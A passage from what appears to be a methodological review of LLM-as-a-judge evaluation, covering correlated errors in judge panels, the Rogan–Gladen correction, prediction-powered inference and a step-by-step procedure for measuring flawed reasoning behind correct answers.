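Jayarao and colleagues compared several remedies on one judge, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the judge's accuracy on two RewardBench categories and how much computation each remedy used on the reasoning tasks, relative to the original judge.

| Change to the judge | Reasoning tasks | Hard chat tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 60.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 77.8% | 61.7% | 3.0 |
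| Rubric | 78.5% | 68.9% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 85.7% | 70.3% | 1.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 2.5 |

Combining repeated verdicts tripled the cost and gained less than two points, which suggests that few of the judge's errors were random. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict gained about 19 points in both categories. It also made verdicts on the reasoning tasks less dependent on order, raising their consistency from 76.4% to 96.4%.

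This may overstate the benefit for measuring the gap, because picking the response with the right answer doesn't help when only the reasoning is flawed. The judge was also small, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reasoning effort made no significant difference to accuracy in their test of larger models. A judge also needs some minimum ability, since the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 46.6% on hard chat tasks even when it reasoned first.

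Rubrics helped most on tasks that required applying a policy. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on safety tasks rose from 84.2% to 95.3% with rubrics, and to 87.7% with reasoning first. In Sage, having a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A fixed rubric should also stop a judge from applying different standards to the original and altered versions of a question, but the judge will repeat any mistake in the rubric.

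Training a model specifically to judge has mixed results. On Sage's hard questions, such training reduced the share of order-dependent verdicts from 81.5% to 52.8% for one 7-billion-parameter model but raised it from 68.7% to 75.7% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

### Why five judges can be worth two

Researchers often use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel, which works only if the judges make different errors. Suppose k judges have the same error rate, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k times the variance for one judge. A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of 1/n times that of one judge. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective size:

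n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With five judges and a correlation ρ of 0.4, the effective number of independent judges, n, is 5/2.6, or about 1.9. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise n above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found values close to these. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task that resembles checking a step of reasoning. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. All nine judges together were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and five were equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

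The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, Kohli identified the best judge from its results on the same items, and a researcher who has to choose in advance may choose a worse one. The correct labels were the majority votes of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the errors the judges shared may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

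Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The trio in the second row is GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
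| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The trio plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All of these | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Effective size measures how much independent information a panel adds, not how accurate its verdicts are. The trio had the smallest effective size but the highest accuracy. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3% against the trio's 68.0%. Adding weaker judges can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task.

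The evidence on whether judges from different families make more independent errors is also mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still outperformed every member. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes, so researchers need to measure the overlap on their own task.

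Having the judges debate doesn't reliably solve the problem. On hard questions in Sage, 24.5% of verdicts from a panel of three strong models depended on the order of the answers, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone. A debate between several roles played by Qwen3-4B raised the share from 38.6% to 65.1%, while the same method with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8%. The deliberating jury described earlier did better at finding wrong steps, but it used different models and gave them detailed grading rules. On edited transcripts of AI agents, Dev and colleagues found that the best group of three judges was right 90.6% of the time, the same as each of the two best single judges.

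Majority voting helps less when judges share errors. Suppose five judges each miss 20% of flawed reasoning. If their errors were independent, the majority would miss about 6%. If instead all five shared a single verdict in 40% of cases and judged independently in the rest, the error correlation would be 0.4 and the majority would miss about 11%. If all five always missed the same flaws, the panel would be no better than one judge. The measured gap is too small when judges miss the same flaws and too large when they object to the same sound reasoning.

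Treating each judge's vote as independent evidence also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs graded by ten judges. In up to 28% of these sets, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once. A study of the gap should base its margin of error on the number of solutions rather than verdicts.

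Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding which verdicts people should check. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among nine judges predicted which verdicts would change under challenge better than repeated grading by one judge did. But checking only disagreements misses the errors that judges share. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that panel majorities were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. In one case, every judge chose the wrong response.

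Ba and colleagues combined three signs that a verdict may be unreliable: uncertainty across the panel, a mismatch between a judge's confidence and what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and, where they had the data, sensitivity to changes in order or rubric. Keeping only the lowest-risk half of the verdicts cut the average error rate from 26.9% to 14.7%. Discarding the other half would distort a measurement of the gap, because hard-to-judge solutions probably contain more flawed reasoning. People would need to grade at least a sample of those solutions, along with some that every judge passed.

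## How judge error changes the measured gap, and how to correct it

A researcher can estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its grades with human grades on a sample of outputs. The researcher can then use those two rates to work out how far the judge's errors have shifted the measured gap and, with enough human grades, correct most of the shift.

### From the true share to the flagged share

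Let F be the share of right answers with flawed reasoning, as before, and let f be the share of right answers that the judge flags. The judge flags flawed reasoning at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and sound reasoning at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. Therefore

f = F × sensitivity + (1 − F) × (1 − specificity)

For the judge in the first section's worked example (sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%) and F at 20%, this gives 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24, or 24%. The measured gap there was therefore 18 points instead of 15.

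The same judge would flag 13.5% of right answers if 5% of them had flawed reasoning, and 52% if 60% did. Its false alarms and missed flaws cancel when F equals (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)], which is one third here. The judge overstates F when F is below one third and understates it when F is higher.

A judge that makes many mistakes may still report an accurate rate if its errors cancel. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an LLM judge to decide whether titles recommended by other models existed in a catalogue. The judge was wrong about 24 of 201 hand-checked titles, but 16 of those errors went one way and 8 the other, so its overall rate was only 4 points off. A popular text-matching rule scored nearly as well on F1, a common measure of accuracy (0.86 against the judge's 0.90), yet it overstated the rate for Amazon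 toys by 28 points. But errors cancel only by luck, and a judge whose errors cancel at one value of F will be off at another.

Since J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the equation above is the same as f = F × J + (1 − specificity). Solving for F gives

F = (f + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.20, which is the true share. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

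*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both raw and corrected rates. Its judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and it detected such pairs with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these values, the formula barely changes a raw rate of 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

The correction is unreliable when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies errors in the other figures. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the answer-blind judges had an average J of about 0.17 on right answers and flagged 37% of them. Given the judges' exact error rates, the formula returns the true share, 16%. If the researchers had measured specificity 3 points too low, it would have returned −2%.

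Ravikumar had this problem with one catalogue. Only three of the hand-checked titles were truly missing, so the specificity estimate depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. The formula also fails if a judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' conversations in which the judge found no defects but people confirmed 23. When f is zero, the corrected share can't be above zero, however many defects there really are.

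### What happens to a comparison

Most claims about the gap compare two models, two tasks, or original and altered questions. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the false-alarm term cancels and the measured difference is J times the true one. The judge above would measure true shares of 10% and 30% as 17% and 31%, so a 20-point difference shrinks to 14 points but keeps the right sign.

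If the judge's error rates differ between conditions, the measured rates of flawed reasoning can differ even when the true rates are equal. Suppose 10% of right answers have flawed reasoning in both conditions and the judge's sensitivity is 80% in both, but its specificity is 95% in condition A and 85% in condition B. The judge flags 0.08 + 0.045 = 12.5% of right answers in A and 0.08 + 0.135 = 21.5% in B, a spurious difference of 9 percentage points.

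Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two effects. In the notation used here,

f_B − f_A = J_A × (F_B − F_A) + F_B × (sensitivity_B − sensitivity_A) + (1 − F_B) × (specificity_A − specificity_B)

The first term is the true difference, scaled down by a factor of J. The other two come from the judge. When flaws are rare, 1 − F_B is close to 1, so a change in the judge's specificity shifts the measured difference by almost the same amount. This matters for perturbation studies, where stray text or an unusual solution may make a judge more likely to flag sound reasoning as flawed.

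Li looked for such shifts in coding agents, where a project's tests provide a result that doesn't depend on the judge. Three judges assessed 20 pairs of related agent versions on 250 software issues. Unequal error rates had a detectable effect in 32 of the 60 comparisons. The judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from more capable agents. In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed an improvement that the test results did not establish. In a separate experiment on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignored. The same algebra applies when judges assess chains of thought instead of code patches, and there is no evident reason to expect their errors to be more even there.

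### What MATCHA's figures allow

The MATCHA study reports how often its judge agreed with people, but not the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so the Rogan–Gladen correction can't be applied. The published figures still set limits on the true share of flawed reasoning. The limits below are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the study.

In the token-level test, Llama-3-8B kept 79.1% of its right answers on SingleEq, and the judge flagged the reasoning behind 10.2 of those 79.1 points. So f = 10.2/79.1 = 12.9%, compared with the 27.4% calculated earlier for GSM8K. These shares are based on roughly 323 and 114 answers, respectively, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

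Let m be the missed flaws and w the false alarms, each as a share of all the right answers graded. The true share is the flagged share plus the misses minus the false alarms, F = f + m − w. Misses and false alarms together make up the disagreement between the judge and people, so m + w = d. Substituting for m gives

F = f + d − 2w

Every false alarm is both a flag and a disagreement, so w lies between zero and the smaller of f and d. On SingleEq, the judge agreed with people 74% of the time, so d is 0.26. If there were no false alarms, F would be 0.129 + 0.26 = 38.9%. If every flag were a false alarm, F would be 0.129 + 0.26 − 0.258 = 13.1%. On GSM8K, agreement was 88%, so d is 0.12 and F lies between 15.4% and 39.4%.

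| | SingleEq | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers flagged | 12.9% | 27.4% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 74% | 88% |
| Possible true share | 13–39% | 15–39% |
| Possible true share, allowing for 50-example samples | 3–52% | 4–51% |

The last row uses the 95% confidence intervals for agreement, which run from 60% to 84% on SingleEq and from 76% to 94% on GSM8K. Even without allowing for this uncertainty, the ranges for the true share of flawed reasoning are almost the same on the two datasets. If the judge mostly missed flaws on SingleEq and mostly raised false alarms on GSM8K, the true share would be higher on the one-step problems. These figures alone therefore don't establish that Llama-3-8B's reasoning is more fragile on multi-step problems.

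The calculation assumes that the human-graded examples resemble the outputs behind the flagged shares, and there is some reason to doubt this. The same algebra puts bounds on the judge's sensitivity, which is (f − w)/F. Sensitivity is at most 33% on SingleEq, or 45% with the most favourable agreement rate in the interval, and at least 69% on GSM8K at the reported agreement rate. Either the judge was much worse at finding flaws on one-step problems, an unequal error that distorts comparisons, or the SingleEq sample contained a different mix of outputs. Jiang and colleagues describe the samples only as random examples from each dataset. Because the search grades repeatedly, false alarms may also be more common per question than per verdict.

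A table comparing the judge's verdicts with the human ones would narrow these ranges considerably. For GSM8K, people could have graded all of the roughly 114 kept answers instead of using the judge.

### How uncertain a corrected share is

An interval for a corrected share has to reflect two samples, the outputs that only the judge graded and the calibration set that people graded too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them. They treat a correct response as the positive case, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here. After conversion, the variance of the corrected share is

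[ f(1 − f)/n + F² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − F)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₂ ] / J²

where n is the number of outputs graded by the judge, m₁ is the number of flawed outputs in the calibration set and m₂ the number of sound ones. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. Lee and colleagues first add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable for small calibration sets.

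With the 750 right answers from the worked example, a calibration set of 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs, and no imaginary verdicts, the corrected share is 20% with a margin of ±10.9 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of the right answers are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects every sound answer.

It therefore helps to spend more of the labels on sound outputs. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with low error rates:

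m₁ / m₂ ≈ [f / (1 − f)] × √[(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − specificity)]

Here the ratio of flawed to sound outputs is 0.316 × 1.41 = 0.45, which means 31 flawed and 69 sound outputs, and the margin falls to ±10.0 points. The error rates aren't known in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind. But nobody knows which outputs are flawed until someone has graded them. In this example, a random sample of 100 right answers would contain about 20 flawed and 80 sound ones, which gives almost the same margin as the 31/69 split.

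Those 100 random labels can also estimate the share of flawed solutions without any judge. If people find 20 flawed solutions among them, the margin is ±7.8 points, narrower than with the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. By their condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% when half of the outputs are flawed, 89% when a fifth are, and 96% when a twentieth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of responses, reached the required level, although GPT-4.1-mini reached it on an easier benchmark.

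### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the human estimate and uses the judge only to correct for an unrepresentative sample. In its tuned version, PPI++, the estimate is

F = h + λ × (f_rest − f_sample)

where h is the share that people found flawed in the labelled sample, f_sample is the share of that sample flagged by the judge, and f_rest is the share it flagged among all the other outputs.

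Suppose people grade 100 of the 750 right answers and find flawed reasoning in 23. The judge flags 28% of those 100 but only 24% of the other 650. The sample therefore seems to contain more flawed reasoning than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 23%. The weight λ sets how much lower. The value that minimises the variance here is 0.53, which gives an estimate of 0.23 + 0.53 × (0.24 − 0.28) = 0.21. If the judge does no better than chance, J is zero and the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by zero. The best λ is also zero in that case, which leaves the human estimate unchanged.

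The table compares the methods using the judge from the worked example, with 100 answers graded by people and 650 graded by the judge alone. The margins are calculated from the true rates, without small-sample adjustments.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flagged share, uncorrected (all 750) | 24% | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | ±10.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±7.8 points |
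| PPI, with λ fixed at 1 | 20% | ±7.5 points |
| PPI++ | 20% | ±6.2 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only one centred on the wrong value. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would narrow the margin further but would not correct the value it is centred on.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no method of this general kind beats PPI++. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with about 45 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals were too wide to be useful.

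How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that a corrected sample is worth as

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N)]

with N_lab human labels among N outputs. The worked example's judge has a ρ² of 0.43, so 100 labels are worth about 159. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using from a ρ² of about 0.4 and not worth the trouble below 0.2. The answer-blind physics judges had a ρ² of about 0.02 on right answers, which means that 100 labels combined with their verdicts would be worth only one or two more than 100 labels alone.

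Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the share of flawed outputs differs between the calibration set and the outputs under study. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share, but PPI's estimate does, because it starts from the average of the labelled sample. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate under such a shift and PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for its own method, which learns to translate judge scores into human ones. It needed fewer labels, but its estimates were off by 14 points when the calibration mix was 30% or 70% positive, while Rogan–Gladen's bias averaged less than one point. PPI therefore needs reweighting if a researcher has deliberately made half of the calibration set flawed.

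### Why each condition needs its own labels

Although sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, measuring them once and reusing them for every model can produce badly wrong estimates, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the right answer. Fiedler then tried to estimate each model's accuracy from these verdicts.

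On the biology questions, Gemma got 76.6% right and Qwen 71.8%, a true difference of +4.8 points. The judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's solutions and 82.6% of Qwen's, a raw difference of −12.7 points. Correcting both acceptance rates with the judge's error rates on Qwen's outputs widened the difference to −33.0 points (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4).

The correction failed for Gemma because it used judge error rates measured on Qwen's outputs. On those outputs, the judge accepted 98.8% of solutions with right answers and 60.5% of those with wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.383. Applied to Gemma, the correction gives an estimated accuracy of (0.699 − 0.605) / 0.383, or about 25%, whereas Gemma's actual accuracy was 76.6%. The judge accepted only 74.6% of Gemma's right answers, not the 98.8% that the correction assumed. This lowered the estimate, and dividing by J magnified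 the error.

Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates no longer gave a falsely confident result, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ estimated a gap of +14.9 points, which has the correct sign, but its interval of +5.9 to +23.7 narrowly excludes the true gap. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled third of the questions, and that third may have favoured Gemma by chance.

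Fiedler measured judge error against whether the answer was correct, so a judge that rightly rejected flawed reasoning behind a correct answer would be counted as wrong. Some of the judge's apparent strictness with Gemma could therefore be the gap itself. The example shows how differing error rates affect a correction, but not how well Mistral Large grades reasoning. Calibrating a judge to measure the gap requires human labels of the reasoning, not an answer key.

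Li's coding study found the same problem on a larger scale. Correcting a new agent version with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The error can grow because a reused correction removes the shrinkage but also divides the part of the gap caused by unequal error rates by J, which is less than 1. In the earlier example, where 10% are flawed in both conditions, correcting B with A's rates gives (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 22%, so the false difference grows from 9 points to 12.

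A researcher could test first whether the error rates are equal, but that requires labels from both conditions, which sharing was supposed to make unnecessary. The test can also miss differences that matter. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was within its margin of error, yet the shared correction turned a true difference of +0.3 points into −8.9. High agreement with people doesn't prevent false findings either. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81, but the chance of finding a significant difference where there was none was 37% instead of the intended 5%.

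Each model and each condition therefore needs its own calibration labels. A study like MATCHA's would need separate labels for each model, for each dataset, and for original and altered questions.

Judges may save fewer labels in such comparisons than they do for a single rate. If a model reasons badly about the same questions before and after a change, few questions differ between the two conditions, so the judge has little to predict. Li shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of extra labels the judge is equivalent to is multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − r_e), where r is the correlation between the true outcomes in the two conditions and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors. For example, suppose a judge makes 100 human labels as informative as 175 for a single rate. If r is 0.6 and r_e is 0.3, the gain of 75 labels falls to 43 when estimating the difference. In Li's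 data, which used test results on 80 tasks in place of human labels, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by 5%.

### A procedure for measuring and reporting a gap

The steps below combine these results for a study that compares reasoning on original and altered questions. The same steps apply when the conditions are two models or two training methods.

1. Write down what counts as a flaw, including how to treat minor errors, errors that the model later corrects, and missing steps. Give the judge and the human graders the same rules. Fix the judge's version and prompt before the main study, and tune them only on outputs that will play no part in it. Arawjo warns that adjusting a prompt after looking at disagreements in the calibration set makes the judge seem better than it is.

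2. Have people check that the altered questions keep their meaning. Jiang and colleagues did this for 50 questions from each dataset and found that the meaning survived in 98% of cases on SingleEq, 94% on GSM8K and 88% on StrategyQA. Exclude any question that fails, or report results with and without such questions.

3. Include unaltered controls. Run the original questions again and grade the new reasoning exactly as for the altered ones, with the same judge, the same reference material and the same number of attempts. Their flagged share is the baseline. If the alteration comes from a search, add a second control with random changes of the same size. If the search stops at the first flag, let the controls stop there too.

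4. Check the answers with a program and report how many right answers the model kept in each condition. Add a matched comparison, limited to questions that the model got right in both.

5. Test the judge with planted errors before paying for a large calibration set. Take solutions with right answers that people have found sound, insert one error in half of them without changing the final answer, and mix them with the untouched half. Vary the errors, and include missing steps as well as false statements. The untouched solutions give a first estimate of specificity and the others a first estimate of sensitivity. If J is low, replace the judge or plan to rely on human grades. Planted errors are often easier to notice than natural ones, so a good result here is only a reason to continue, and its sensitivity should not go into the final correction.

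6. Draw a random sample of right answers from every condition for people to grade, using the same questions across conditions where possible. Two people should grade each solution without knowing the judge's verdict or the condition. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, but that is a minimum for the statistics to behave and not enough for a small effect. With shares near 20% and a judge like the one in the worked example, measuring a 5-point difference to within 5 points takes about 300 labels per condition if the samples are independent.

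7. Estimate the flawed share in each condition with PPI++, using that condition's own labels. To find the margin for the difference, resample whole questions, so that the original and altered versions of a question stay together. Compare the result with the estimate from human labels alone. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, look for a fault in the sampling. Multiply each flawed share by that condition's accuracy to get the gap in points.

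8. Report the raw flagged share, the human-only share and the corrected share, each with its interval, for every condition. Add the full table of judge verdicts against human verdicts, and state how the graders settled disagreements. If J is low or differs clearly between conditions, Fiedler's advice is to weaken the claim and not to pick whichever estimate looks best.
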